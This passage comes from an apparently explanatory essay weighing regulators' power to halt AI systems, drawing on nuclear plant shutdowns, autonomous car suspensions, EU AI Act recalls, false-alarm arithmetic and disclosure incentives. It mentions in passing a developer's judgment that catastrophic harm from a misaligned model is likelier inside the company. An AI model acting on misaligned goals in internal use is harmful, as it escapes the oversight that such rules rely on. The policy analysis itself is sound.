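Finally, halting an AI system may leave the hazard in place, whereas a cold reactor cannot eject a nozzle. Anthropic judged that catastrophic harm from misalignment was less likely to come from customers' use of its models than from use inside the company. A recall under Article 93 takes a model off the market, but the clause does not mention the developer's own use. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can recall the copies that others have downloaded.

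### The case against readier halts

Waymo claims that its cars have 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. If that held on freeways, human drivers taking over the barred trips would have about five and a half times as many injury crashes, and the DMV's order would then cause more injuries than it prevented. But the figure is an average over all of Waymo's driverless miles, so it is weak evidence about the risk to construction workers in closed lanes. The DMV limited the harm its order could do by letting Waymo keep driving on city streets.

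An order to shut down Davis-Besse would have had simpler consequences than an order to halt an AI system, because other plants could replace its electricity. When an authority halts an AI system, the replacement may be worse. For example, users of a halted chatbot can switch within minutes to one from a developer that tests less and publishes nothing.

False alarms are another serious objection. Suppose that 2 in 100 models under suspicion are dangerous, and that an evaluation flags 90 percent of the dangerous ones and 10 percent of the safe ones. For every 100 models, it would flag about 1.8 dangerous ones and 9.8 safe ones, so roughly five out of six halts would be mistakes. An authority that halted on every flag would soon lose the confidence of the public and the courts. These false alarms are a good argument against long halts based on a single test, but a weaker one against a pause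 of a few days for a second test, which would remove most of them with little disruption.

Halting AI systems more readily could also leave authorities knowing less about incidents. Brando Benifei, who helped guide the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post, as 高 reports. Anthropic likewise published its first three incidents itself. If every disclosure brought a restriction, companies would have a reason to search their records less thoroughly, and the fourth incident might never have been found. FirstEnergy had that incentive in 2001 and kept its photographs of rust at the plant.

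Authorities can reduce the problem by being more lenient about faults a company reports than about faults it conceals. The DMV did this in effect when it cited Cruise's misleading account as a separate ground for suspension. Authorities can also seek information from other sources. People who work with developers can now report violations to the AI Office through a confidential channel.
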